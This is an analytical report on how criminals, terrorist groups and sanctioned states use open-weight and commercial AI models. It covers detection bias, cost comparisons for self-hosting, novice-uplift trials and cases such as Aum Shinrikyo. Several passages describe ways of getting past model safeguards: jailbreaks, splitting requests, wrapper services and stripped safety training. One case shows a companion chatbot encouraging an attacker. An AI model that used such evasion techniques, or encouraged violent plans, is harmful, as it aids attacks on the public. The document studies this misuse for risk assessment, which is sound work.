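Leaked documents and official publications can cover organizations that never post on forums. Either a procurement notice or a research paper may name the exact model, since the notice has to specify what suppliers should deliver and the paper describes its method. Neither proves that anyone used the model in an operation, because the purchase may fall through and the paper may describe an experiment. Militaries that publish more will also look more active. Leaks depend on chance and on what the leaker chooses to share.

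Internet scans are a newer source of information on open models. According to KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026), the security firm Rapid7 scanned 7,675 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a free program for using open models, in November 2026 and found signs of outside access on 4,209 (55%). An intruder on such a server gets free computing power, and any records of the intruder's requests are stored on someone else's machine.

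Decoy servers can show what some attackers want. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 fake AI servers that received 426,832 requests in four weeks. Only about 6% of the 11,312 internet addresses that contacted them were used to request output from a model, and roughly three-quarters of requests just checked what was available. Scans and decoys both miss an attacker who runs a model on a properly secured private server.

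### Correcting the count

Suppose investigators know of 40 cases of misuse with closed models and 10 with self-hosted open models. Open models then account for 20% of known cases. To estimate the real number of each, divide the known cases by the share that investigators find:

*real cases = known cases ÷ share found*

If half of closed-model misuse is discovered, the 40 known cases imply 80 in total. If only a twentieth of open-model misuse is discovered, the 10 known cases imply 200. Open models would then account for 71% of all misuse, compared with 20% of known cases.

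The table keeps the same 50 known cases and changes only the shares found. Each result is the open models' share of real misuse.

| Share of open misuse found | 80% of closed misuse found | 50% of closed misuse found | 10% of closed misuse found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 67% | 56% | 20% |
| 5% | 80% | 71% | 33% |
| 1% | 95% | 93% | 71% |

The estimated share of misuse that involves open models ranges from 5% to 95%, depending only on the ratio between the detection rates for closed-model and open-model misuse. There are four known closed-model cases for every open-model one, so open-model misuse is more common if investigators are more than four times as likely to find a closed-model case. That seems plausible because closed providers can search their own logs, but it remains a guess.

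The small number of detected cases adds to the uncertainty. At a 5% detection rate, each additional open-weight case found raises the estimated total by 20. If there are 200 cases, investigators could easily find seven or 13 by chance instead of the expected 10, and they would estimate 140 or 260. Finding no cases wouldn't prove that none exist. With 58 cases and a 5% chance of finding each, investigators would still have about a 5% chance of finding none.

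Detection rates also differ between attackers, which matters more for judging who gains most. Suppose careless amateurs and disciplined groups are each behind 100 of the 200 cases of open-weight misuse. If investigators find 9% of the amateurs' cases and 1% of the groups', they will know of nine amateur cases and one group case. Amateurs will seem to account for 90% of the misuse when they account for half. Multiplying both counts by 20 would correct the total but leave the amateurs' share at 90%.

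Moderately resourced attackers may be especially easy to miss, because a group with the staff to run a large model on its own hardware is also more likely to have someone who secures its servers.

### Errors that inflate open misuse

Some evidence overstates the threat from AI in general or open models in particular. Security firms sell protection against the attacks they describe, and Unit 42's account of the attacker in China advertises Palo Alto Networks' products. The account describes the attacker's AI agent as a working, end-to-end offensive system, even though the agent's own attacks failed. The confirmed damage, including data stolen from three organizations, came from attacks the attacker carried out by hand.

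Criminals' claims about their AI tools are unreliable evidence of misuse, because forum posters boast and sellers mislabel their products. Xanthorox, a criminal AI service, was advertised as self-hosted, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it ran on Gemini and other companies' products. Anyone who trusted the advertisement would have recorded misuse of a closed model as misuse of an open one. Check Point Research notes that earlier "dark" AI services largely failed to deliver what they promised.

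Researchers' experiments can look like attacks too. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* treats the size of the model named in PromptLock's code as a hint that the program was research and not a working criminal tool. Closed cases also include false alarms, because Biasini's team often couldn't tell whether someone testing a system for weaknesses had the owner's permission.

These errors matter more for open cases because the correction for undetected misuse counts each known open case as 20 and each known closed case as two. Suppose four of the 10 open cases were really closed services with misleading advertisements. There would then be 44 known closed cases and six open ones, which imply totals of 88 closed and 120 open at the original detection rates. The open share would fall from 71% to 58%. If two of the remaining six were research projects, the open total would fall to 80 and the share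 to 48%.

Incident databases that rely on published accounts share these biases. OECD's *AI-Augmented Cyberattack Compromises 600+ FortiGate Firewalls Globally* (2026) is a database entry about the firewall attacks, with an AI-generated summary that draws on an article. Counting both this entry and Amazon's report would count the same attacker twice.

Predictions of misuse also need to be distinguished from known cases. A commentary in Lawfare argues that a low-skilled hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could now automate the same work with Qwen 3.6 on local hardware. This is plausible given how open models have improved, but it isn't evidence that anyone has done it.

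### What would narrow the range

Comparing two independent sources could give a rough detection rate for closed models. Suppose researchers find 20 attackers through exposed servers, all of whom had accounts with the same provider. If the provider had already banned 10 of them, it catches about half of such attackers. The attacker in China is one case of this kind. OpenAI had disabled an account that it believes belonged to that person before Unit 42 shared its findings.

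This method would probably overestimate detection, since people who leave servers exposed may also be easier to catch. A provider could check the result by having authorized testers misuse a set of accounts and counting how many are detected by staff who haven't been told about the test.

Self-hosted models have no provider records to compare known cases against, but police seizures could help estimate how much misuse is detected because they usually start with the crime, not the AI model. If police found that 30 of 100 seized criminal computers had run open models for crimes, and only two of the 30 cases were already known, the detection rate would be about 7%. The true rate could be lower because police catch careless criminals more often.

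Companies that investigate break-ins could record which model an attacker used, whether the attacker ran it or used someone else's service, and how sure they are of each finding. Firms that host open models could publish the number of accounts they ban for abuse. Providers of closed models could publish their total number of bans and any changes in their detection methods, so that outsiders could tell whether misuse had risen or detection had improved.

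## Criminals' choice between commercial and self-hosted models

A criminal who wants to use AI can open a commercial account, steal someone else's, subscribe to a service that caters to criminals, or run an open model on rented or bought hardware. Criminals discuss these options on forums and in chat groups, so researchers know more about why criminals choose one option over another than about why spies or terrorists do, although the most careful criminals rarely post.

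Much of the work criminals want from AI is ordinary. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) lists writing phishing messages, translating conversations with victims, fixing code, forging documents and sorting stolen data. A commercial service will often do these tasks, but is likely to refuse to write working ransomware.

| Option | Output quality | Price | Refusals | Risk of a ban | Who can keep records | Effort |
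|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own commercial account | Best | Low | Common for openly harmful requests | High if the provider notices | The provider | Low at first, then constant work to replace accounts |
| Stolen account or key | Best | Very low, since the victim pays for the use | The same | High, and the owner may notice too | The provider and perhaps the owner | Finding or buying replacements |
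| Criminal subscription | Varies, and the seller may lie | Dozens to thousands of dollars | Few, if it works as advertised | Mostly the seller's problem, but the service may vanish | The seller, and any company whose model the seller uses | Very low |
| Open model on rented chips | Depends on the model | By the hour | Few, once someone has removed the safeguards | Low | The cloud company has an account and a payment | High |
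| Open model on own machine | Limited by the hardware | High at the start | The same | None | Nobody else | High |

A small-time scammer may care mostly about price and effort. A ransomware crew that wants a model to read a victim's stolen files has more reason to worry about the records a commercial provider keeps, since the files would tie the crew's account to a particular crime.

### What criminals said in early 2026

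Check Point Research studied criminal forums in January and February 2026 and found people of every skill level looking into self-hosting models. They wanted to escape moderation, avoid bans and keep their work private. Few had benefited much. Forum members quoted $5,000 to $50,000 for a local setup, depending on the performance they wanted, and three to twelve months for training. They admitted the models "hallucinate a lot" without heavy investment.

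The more established criminals tried to work out whether local models were worth the expense. They asked what the hardware would cost, whether the output would be reliable enough to use, and whether AI-written malware could get past current security software. One active seller of hacking tools had already concluded that running models locally was "more of a burden than something productive", and that commercial models remained useful despite their growing restrictions.

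That verdict counts against the argument that moderately resourced attackers gain most from open weights, because a professional tool seller is a clear example of such an attacker. But it is one person's opinion, and it predates the strong open models released later that year.

Forum members were disappointed with self-hosting partly because of the models they were using. Some people with a background in malware had installed uncensored versions of WizardLM 33B and OpenHermes 2.5, hobbyist models from 2023 that were by then more than two years old, and asked them for ransomware, keyloggers, phishing kits and exploits. Their methods were also basic. Other members advised them to write prompts in English or change the precision at which the model stored its weights. People mentioned fine-tuning with LoRA, but Check Point Research saw this as more an aspiration than something they did.

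Check Point Research also cites a comparison from RAPTOR, a legitimate security research tool that someone had shared on a criminal forum. RAPTOR's developers found that commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google consistently wrote exploit code that compiled, at a cost of about $0.03 per software flaw, but they marked local models run through Ollama as "often broken". This is weak evidence about open models in general, because Ollama runs many models of widely varying quality and most of its users pick small ones.

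Commercial services were also becoming harder to misuse. People who asked how to get around Claude's safeguards were told that the easy public methods had stopped working, and that new ones were expensive to develop because the provider eventually closed the accounts involved. Some criminals had begun misusing the configuration of coding agents instead. Others broke requests into innocent-looking parts or recommended providers they considered less strict. Most responded to tighter rules by looking for another way to use commercial models rather than moving to their own hardware.

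A few people who did run local models offered to produce forbidden output for others on request. That is a small, early version of the market in hosted models that Saxe later predicted.

### What criminal AI services run on

Sellers of criminal AI services often claim to have solved these problems for their customers. The makers of Xanthorox advertised it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" for generating malware, ransomware and phishing content. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that they had connected several free, open-source programs to commercial models, including Gemini. Customers who chose Xanthorox for its privacy were therefore sending at least some requests to the kind of company they hoped to avoid. Google then disabled the accounts and projects it had linked to the service.

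Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that attackers struggle to develop custom models and rely on mature ones instead. Sellers of criminal AI services would have a strong reason to train or run a good model of their own if it were easy, because a service that depends on Gemini stops working when Google finds the accounts it uses.

Rapid7 describes the same pattern across the market, where most services have no original model. They sell an interface to a commercial model with instructions meant to get around its safeguards, a fine-tuned open model, or some mixture of the two. FraudGPT appeared in mid-2023 at a few hundred dollars a month and now mostly consists of basic wrappers around commercial models. WormGPT's creator shut it down in August 2023, but other sellers kept using the name. Their versions share no code with the original, and many are wrappers around models such as xAI's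 Grok or Mistral's open-weight Mixtral.

Entry-level memberships start at a few dozen dollars, while professional systems can cost thousands. Rapid7 warns that prices are volatile and that some of the cheaper services are scams. It found that sellers at the top of the market were more likely to claim to host models themselves. The Xanthorox case gives some reason to doubt such claims, but they are plausible because a seller with many paying customers can spread the cost of hardware across them and loses the most when a provider bans an account.

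These services make it harder to estimate who gains from open weights. Subscribers to a WormGPT variant built on Mixtral benefit from Mistral's decision to publish the weights, even if they have never heard of Mixtral and couldn't run it. Subscribers to a variant built on Grok don't benefit from that decision, but the two products may look identical from the outside.

At the low end of the market, criminals often use free tools or stolen access to legitimate services instead of paying for criminal ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a thriving black market in stolen API keys. Thieves collect many of them from One API and New API, platforms popular with people whose countries block AI services, by exploiting known weaknesses such as unchanged default passwords. A stolen key lets the thief use a leading model while the victim pays for it. Unlike an open model, a stolen business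 account may also contain source code, customer data and legal drafts, which the thief can sell or use for extortion.

### How many bans make a machine worthwhile

Suppose a crew could buy a $10,000 machine and use it for a year, which works out at about $833 a month. Its alternative is a commercial account at $200 a month, plus $100 each time it has to replace a banned one. (All the prices in this example are illustrative.) The machine is cheaper when:

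*monthly cost of the machine > price of the account + cost per replacement × bans per month*

is no longer true. With these figures, the two sides are equal at (833 − 200) ÷ 100, or 6.3 bans a month. A crew that loses six accounts a month pays $800 and should keep replacing them. At seven, it pays $900 and would save money with the machine.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

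| Change to the example | Bans per month at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3 |
| The machine costs $5,000 | 2.2 |
| The machine costs $50,000 | 39.7 |
| The machine lasts two years | 2.2 |
| The crew uses stolen accounts at $30 each, with no subscription | 27.8 |
| Each ban also costs $200 in lost work | 2.1 |
| The local model earns the crew $800 a month less | 14.3 |
| Avoiding the provider's records is worth $500 a month | 1.3 |

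The first two changes use the lowest and highest prices that Check Point Research saw on the forums. At $50,000, the crew would have to lose more than one account a day for the machine to save money. Stolen accounts also make self-hosting hard to justify, which may be one reason they remain popular.

A model's quality can matter more than hardware prices. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* describes JadePuffer, a ransomware attack in which a single hacker used AI agents for most of the work, from writing exploits to negotiating with the victim. An analyst at the security firm Expel pointed out that the bitcoin address in the ransom demand may have been a hallucination, and that the attack had not encrypted the victim's data in a way that would let anyone recover it. A criminal who gives a made-up address doesn't get paid. If a weaker local model makes such mistakes more often,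 they can easily cost the crew more than the $633 monthly price difference between the machine and an account that never gets banned.

Privacy, by contrast, favors self-hosting. The $500 in the last row is what a crew would pay to avoid a 1% chance each month that a provider's records lead to an arrest, if it thinks the arrest would cost it $50,000. A crew that takes this risk seriously has reason to self-host at only two bans a month. One that works from a country where the police ignore it might place no value on privacy. If the crew counts both the privacy benefit and the $800 in lost earnings, commercial and self-hosted models cost the same at 9.3 bans a month.

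The example also makes self-hosting look cheaper than it is, because no $10,000 machine can run one of the strongest open models. The eight H200s that GLM-5.2 needs would cost $256,000, or about $21,300 a month over a year. Buying them to escape bans would make sense only for a crew that lost more than 211 accounts a month.

Renting chips by the hour can cost less than using a commercial account that gets banned three times a month. At the same $3 per chip-hour as before, eight H200s cost $24 an hour, so a crew that saves up its difficult requests and runs the model for 20 hours a month would pay $480. It could keep a cheap commercial account for translation and other innocent-looking work, and rent chips only for requests that would get the account banned. The crew would need someone who can set up the model. The cloud company would have a record of the payment, but not necessarily of what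 the crew asked the model.

How often a commercial provider bans criminals depends largely on the kind of crime they commit. A romance scammer who only asks for translations might keep one account for a year, and would then have no reason to buy a machine to run an open-weight model. Someone who openly requests malware all day could lose several accounts a week, and would benefit much more from open weights. Better detection by the provider would widen this difference.

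### Signs of a shift later in 2026

Open models improved a great deal after Check Point's study, so criminals' low opinion of them should have changed. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) claims that it did. Flashpoint, which monitors criminal forums and chat channels, counted over 22 million posts in the first half of 2026 that discussed or advertised AI for criminal purposes. It concluded that criminals had stopped experimenting and now had the skill and software to run unrestricted models on their own equipment, which hid much malicious work from defenders.

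The count doesn't establish this, because it covers criminal uses of AI in general and gives no share for local models. Flashpoint also mentions heavy advertising spam on the channels it watches, and a seller who posts the same advertisement 1,000 times adds 1,000 posts without adding any users. *Threat Zone 2026*, by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, analyzed just over 7,400 forum and Telegram posts about AI models and tools. Flashpoint's total is about 3,000 times as large, which probably reflects how the two companies collect and filter posts more than how many criminals use AI. BI.ZONE found interest both in getting around commercial models' restrictions and in uncensored alternatives, so the posts it analyzed don't show a clear move from one to the other.

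Flashpoint also treats a decline in public troubleshooting as a sign of maturity. People who no longer ask for help with local models may have learned to run them, but they may also have given up or moved to a private channel. Flashpoint also reports that criminals are building both their own unrestricted models and ways around the safeguards of commercial ones. They would have little reason to work around those safeguards if local models met their needs. Flashpoint sells intelligence from hard-to-reach forums, so it benefits if customers believe that the threat has moved out of sight.

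Downloads are better evidence of demand. The security company ThreatDown counted more than 22 million downloads in 30 days for the 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored" (reported in Alger 2026). Most of these users are probably not criminals, since people also want uncensored models to write fiction, do security research or avoid refusals. One person or automated system can also download a model many times. The figure does show that getting an unrestricted model is no longer an obstacle, so if criminals still prefer commercial services, they have other reasons.

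Aaron Walton, an analyst at Expel, told Axios in July that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models demanded considerable technical expertise and computing resources. Axios reported in the same article that open models were approaching the hacking ability of the leading closed ones and that underground markets were selling access to unrestricted models. Both can be true, because a model that performs well on tests is of little use to a criminal who can't get it running.

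Reports of actual attacks fit Walton's description, with the usual caution that closed providers find and publicize more cases:

- In June, Kashif (2026), in *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*, described an attacker with little skill who did all this with closed models.
- In September, Anthropic reported on breaches linked to ShinyHunters, a well-known data-theft and extortion group, according to Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Experienced criminals were therefore still using Claude after GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had come out, or at least shortly before.
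- In October, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) described a campaign that stole data from South Korean financial institutions. The attacker reportedly combined Claude Code with DeepSeek.
- In December, *Apereo hacks show how hard an experienced hacker can go* (2026) told of a single hacker who used "open-source AI tools" to break into three organizations in five days through software from Apereo, and who improved the AI's work each time with human feedback.

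The December case seems to fit the shift that Flashpoint described, but "open-source AI tools" can mean either an open model or a free harness. Xanthorox also used open-source tools, and connected them to Gemini, a commercial model.

### Four groups and their token budgets

In October 2026, the American security company CrowdStrike published a more detailed comparison that followed four groups using AI agents to make decisions and carry out commands during attacks. Between May and August, the groups reportedly used mostly Claude, with some DeepSeek. Two had built sophisticated harnesses and two had simple ones, according to Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*.

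The groups with simple harnesses still broke into many organizations. CrowdStrike concluded that the main barrier to running such campaigns on a large scale was the budget for tokens, not the engineering. It expected low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous over the following 12 months.

This weakens one argument that skilled attackers should gain most from open weights. If a simple harness is enough, less skilled groups can get much of the benefit from a strong model as long as somebody else runs it. However, four groups are a small sample, and CrowdStrike chose them because they had carried out attacks, so the report would leave out groups that tried a simple harness and failed.

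If tokens are the main constraint, the low price of open models may matter to criminals as much as their lack of safeguards. At the prices AISI estimated, $1,000 buys 11 attempts on its simulated network with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got much less far per attempt, so the extra attempts are most useful when a criminal can try thousands of weakly defended targets and needs only a few successes. A better model is usually worth the extra money when the target is a single well-guarded company.

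DeepSeek could sell access this cheaply without publishing any weights. Publishing them lets other companies host the model, which holds prices down through competition and gives customers DeepSeek has banned another provider. A criminal with a stolen API key doesn't need low prices or another provider, because the victim pays for the tokens, at least until the victim notices the charges.

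## Lone actors and terrorist groups

Unlike a criminal gang, which can send thousands of phishing messages and profit from the few that work, someone planning a terrorist attack usually gets one attempt. They often have to work with physical materials and may go to prison if one acquaintance becomes suspicious. An AI model helps with only some of these difficulties, and how much it helps depends on whether the attacker is a novice working alone, an expert working alone or an organized group.

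| Limit | Lone novice | Lone expert | Organized group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Has little, and can't tell good advice from bad | Strong in one field, with gaps elsewhere | Can recruit people who have it |
| Hands-on skill | Little | Strong in the same field | Depends on its recruits |
| Materials | What the public can buy | Sometimes more, through a job | Can set up companies or use territory it controls |
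| Money | Savings | Savings and a salary | Thousands to tens of millions of dollars |
| Secrecy | Nobody else needs to know, but many are careless | Colleagues may notice | Any member may talk |
| Time | As long as the motivation lasts | Evenings and weekends, possibly for years | Years, unless the police step in |

A model can supply knowledge and save time. It can also replace a person whom the attacker would otherwise have to ask, which helps with secrecy. It can't supply materials or practiced hands. The novice therefore has the most to learn from a model but still faces most of the other limits afterwards, while an expert may need only a few missing pieces. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, an army biodefense researcher who already had the skill and the laboratory. (He died before any trial, and some scientists dispute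 the finding.)

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had almost everything a lone attacker lacks: thousands of members, science graduates among its leaders, income from its businesses, and buildings where it could work undisturbed. It spent tens of millions of dollars on sarin, a nerve agent, and planned to make tons of it.

Aum Shinrikyo never came close to that amount. Its sarin killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and injured thousands. The cult also tried for several years to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but these biological attacks caused no known deaths, and the anthrax it released in 1993 was a harmless strain.

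The cult's chemists knew how to make sarin in small amounts but could not get a factory to work, and money was clearly not the main problem. They also had to work in secret, and they made the sarin for the subway attack in a hurry because the cult expected a police raid. Better access to knowledge could have helped, since a good adviser might have caught some of the biologists' mistakes, but it would not have got the factory working.

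One group's failures are weak evidence of how the next group will do. Aum also had years to learn from its mistakes, and the police did not stop it until after it attacked the subway.

### Two trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can make up for a lack of hands-on skill. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had access to a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but involved a virus that doesn't cause disease. One group could use only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

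Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help more with single steps. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. Pooling the tasks, the team estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

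Models may still help novices despite this result. The team had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold rise from 6.6%.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on written and computer-based tasks. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems relevant to security, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for those with only the internet, and accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Experts had also attempted four of the sets without AI, and novices with models beat them on three.

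The tasks explain much of the difference between the two results. To answer a written question, a novice can copy the right answer from the model. The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices added little and sometimes lowered the score. In the laboratory, someone still has to carry out the model's answer and notice when it's wrong. The models frequently recommended incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and the novices had trouble recognizing these errors. Both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because watching someone do a procedure teaches things that text doesn't.

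The scoring also differed. Hong and colleagues' main measure required success at all three tasks, while Zhang and colleagues averaged accuracy over many problems. One of Zhang and colleagues' results suggests that the model's advantage lies largely in finding information. On a virology problem where every participant received the key scientific paper at the start, novices with models did no better than those without.

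Both studies measured uplift over the internet alone, and most of the models they named were closed, so neither measured what a novice gains from open weights. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a novice attacker would have to find. However, the best open models of late 2026 are probably stronger than the closed models of mid-2025, so a novice who can get one running may now have help at least as good as the people in these trials had.

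A trial to isolate the effect of a release would give every participant internet access, an ordinary commercial AI account and the older open models. Half would also get the new open model, which they would have to set up themselves. The difference in performance between the two halves would be the gain from release. It could easily be close to zero for novices, since some of them would never get the model working.

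### What open weights add

Unlike a commercial service, open weights let this group use a model that never refuses, without an account in anyone's name or a provider who might notice the plan and report it.

The first is worth less than it sounds, because commercial models refuse unreliably. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for the US Congress, posed as ordinary users and created viable attack plans with common AI platforms, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026. They succeeded with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the plans included bombings in American cities and attacks on the electrical grid, as Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, recounts. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of the novices with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards.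 (That is weaker than saying they had none, since some may simply not have mentioned it.)

Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, ran a pilot study of how AI models respond to requests for help with terrorism. Its director, Adam Hadley, describes the pilot in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*. His team graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open. The models fully refused 57% of the time, but two open models whose safety training had been removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

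The gap would be smaller for a persistent attacker. Each request in the pilot was made only once, with no follow-up or jailbreak, and just changing the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. The pilot also found no clear divide between open and closed models with their safeguards intact. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. By October the group had tested more than 130 models, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. But one complete answer about a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail a model that had handled hundreds of other requests well.

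Plotters probably gain more from having no provider to monitor them than from having a model that doesn't refuse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company flags 2% of a plotter's conversations as suspicious and passes a quarter of those flags to the police. Over 60 conversations, there is a 70% chance that the company flags at least one and a 26% chance that the police hear about the plotter. A fraudster would worry about the 70%, because each flag can get an account closed. A plotter can open another account but can't recover from a visit by the police, so self-hosting helps mainly by removing the 26% risk. That risk is only 2.5% for someone who has five conversations, which makes self-hosting hardly worth the trouble.

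A wanted group in territory that the government doesn't control has less to fear from a provider reporting it to the police, who already know about it. The group might still self-host a model so that a provider can't cut it off or learn where its members are.

### Plots in which chatbot logs became evidence

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* notes that he had discussed his plan with a chatbot. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with the chatbot, a companion on the app Replika. Prosecutors used the messages in court, including some in which the chatbot encouraged him, and a judge sentenced him to nine years.

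In January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, shooting himself before the explosion. Police later published questions he had asked ChatGPT while preparing. That May, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the explosion. The FBI cited records from an AI chat service as evidence that he had looked up information about explosives.

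By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker listed more than 30 plots and attacks in which the attacker used AI as an operational assistant. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths, an average of little more than two deaths per case. An attacker's use of AI doesn't mean that the plot depended on it.

Most of these attackers could probably have run some open model. Even a small model on a home computer can hold a conversation, encourage someone or explain ordinary facts. Chail wanted a companion, which does not require a frontier model, and the soldier had technical training. But neither man had much reason to run a model himself. Chail planned his attack openly with the chatbot, and someone who expects to die may not care what the police later find on his accounts.

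Secrecy matters more to people who produce AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They prefer open models because these run offline on their own devices, with few opportunities for moderation, according to *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025). Many of these offenders are presumably not AI experts. But image models run on an ordinary laptop, while a language model the size of Kimi K3 is too large for an individual's home hardware, as Hadley acknowledges, so individuals would need somebody else to host a stripped version.

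As with other kinds of misuse, the known cases probably leave out the most careful attackers, who also have the most reason to choose open weights.

Less is known about which models organized groups use. Juelich interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, in 2025 and 2026. They told her that the group had begun using AI years earlier, and she describes AI as part of its combat and daily operations. This counts against the idea that such groups are too slow or too poor to adopt AI. It doesn't show that the group needed open-weight models, since commercial chatbots were available for most of that time.

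AI may be especially useful to al-Qaeda and the Islamic State because both are decentralized. Broekaret and Clarke, who study terrorists' use of AI, point out that these networks and their self-appointed followers benefit from anything that makes it easier to plan and prepare an attack. A follower who has never met a member can ask a model for explanations that once had to come from a more experienced accomplice. But that follower is effectively a lone novice and lacks materials and practice just as other lone novices do.

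### The Belfer Center pre-mortem

In October 2026, the Belfer Center, a security research center at Harvard, published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* by Stephen Casper, Juelich and their co-authors. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why. The paper examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack using hacking or biological or chemical weapons. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

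In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper explained that a major event is a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds resemble those in some laws on frontier AI. Casper expects the model involved in such an event will probably be either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one.

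This prediction is easy to satisfy because it rules out only a closed model with good safeguards, and after a disaster many people would conclude that the safeguards had been poor. Separate odds for the open and the closed model would be much more useful for judging how dangerous open releases are. The GAO's tests give some reason to think that the closed model is a serious possibility, at least for a novice who doesn't worry about logs.

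The prediction is about the model, but the definition also affects which attackers are likely. Few of Hong's participants completed even the core laboratory tasks, so a lone novice would find it hard to injure 50 people with a biological or chemical weapon. Aum's subway attack, which probably would have met the definition, took an organization to carry out. A small group might find the $1 billion threshold easier to reach by hacking, which requires no laboratory and at which open models have improved quickly.

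Skeptics of AI terrorism in general had made the main arguments against the pre-mortem before it appeared. In a May 2026 Combating Terrorism Center article on generative AI, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argue that many of the feared attacks are hypothetical and reflect worst-case thinking more than anything terrorists have done. Terrorists have usually preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly predicts that extremists will exploit AI opportunistically, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

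Hadley accepts most of this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that an open model stripped of its safeguards and run on private hardware is cheap, simple and easy to adapt, so it should appeal to terrorists, who usually prefer tools with those qualities. That description fits small models, but it is much less true of the frontier models he is most worried about, which take money and skill to run.

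Physical obstacles are another reason for doubt. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, divide the harm from catastrophic terrorism into three parts:

*expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × severity*

They judge that AI-assisted planning will probably raise the first two. They are less sure about severity, because a better plan doesn't remove the difficulty of carrying it out. Suppose there are ten attempts a year, a fifth succeed, and each success kills three people, for an average of six deaths. If AI raises the number of attempts to 15 and the success rate to 30%, the average rises to 13.5. Deaths more than double, yet no single attack comes near the pre-mortem's threshold. The skeptics could then be right that AI had not transformed terrorism, even though it had killed people. (Averages like this can also hide a small chance of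 a far deadlier attack.)

Past assessments have both overstated and understated the threat from terrorists. Another Combating Terrorism Center article discusses lessons from earlier hype about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. It also notes that before September 11, 2001, senior American officials were so preoccupied with states such as Iraq that they discounted al-Qaeda, despite repeated CIA warnings.

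The pre-mortem may also cover the wrong weapons. Its predictions are about hacking, biology and chemistry, but the attackers in Windsor, Las Vegas and Palm Springs used a crossbow, a vehicle and explosives. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire experts in terrorism. If the first attack to kill 50 people with AI's help is a bombing, the pre-mortem's predictions won't cover it. A commercial chatbot, or a small open model already on thousands of computers, might provide most of the help a novice would need for such an attack, so releasing another frontier model would add little.

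## Sanctioned states without large computing resources

Unlike terrorist groups, Russia, Iran and North Korea have intelligence services that can employ skilled hackers for years and protect them from arrest. But all three countries struggle to buy advanced AI chips, and the leading American AI companies don't serve them. They are therefore the most likely real examples of attackers who can use a strong model but can't build one.

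The United States requires a license to export advanced AI chips to any of the three and normally refuses it. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. A 2017 UN resolution, which China voted for, bars every country from selling North Korea most machinery and electronics. Money is less of a problem, at least for North Korea, which the FBI blamed for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

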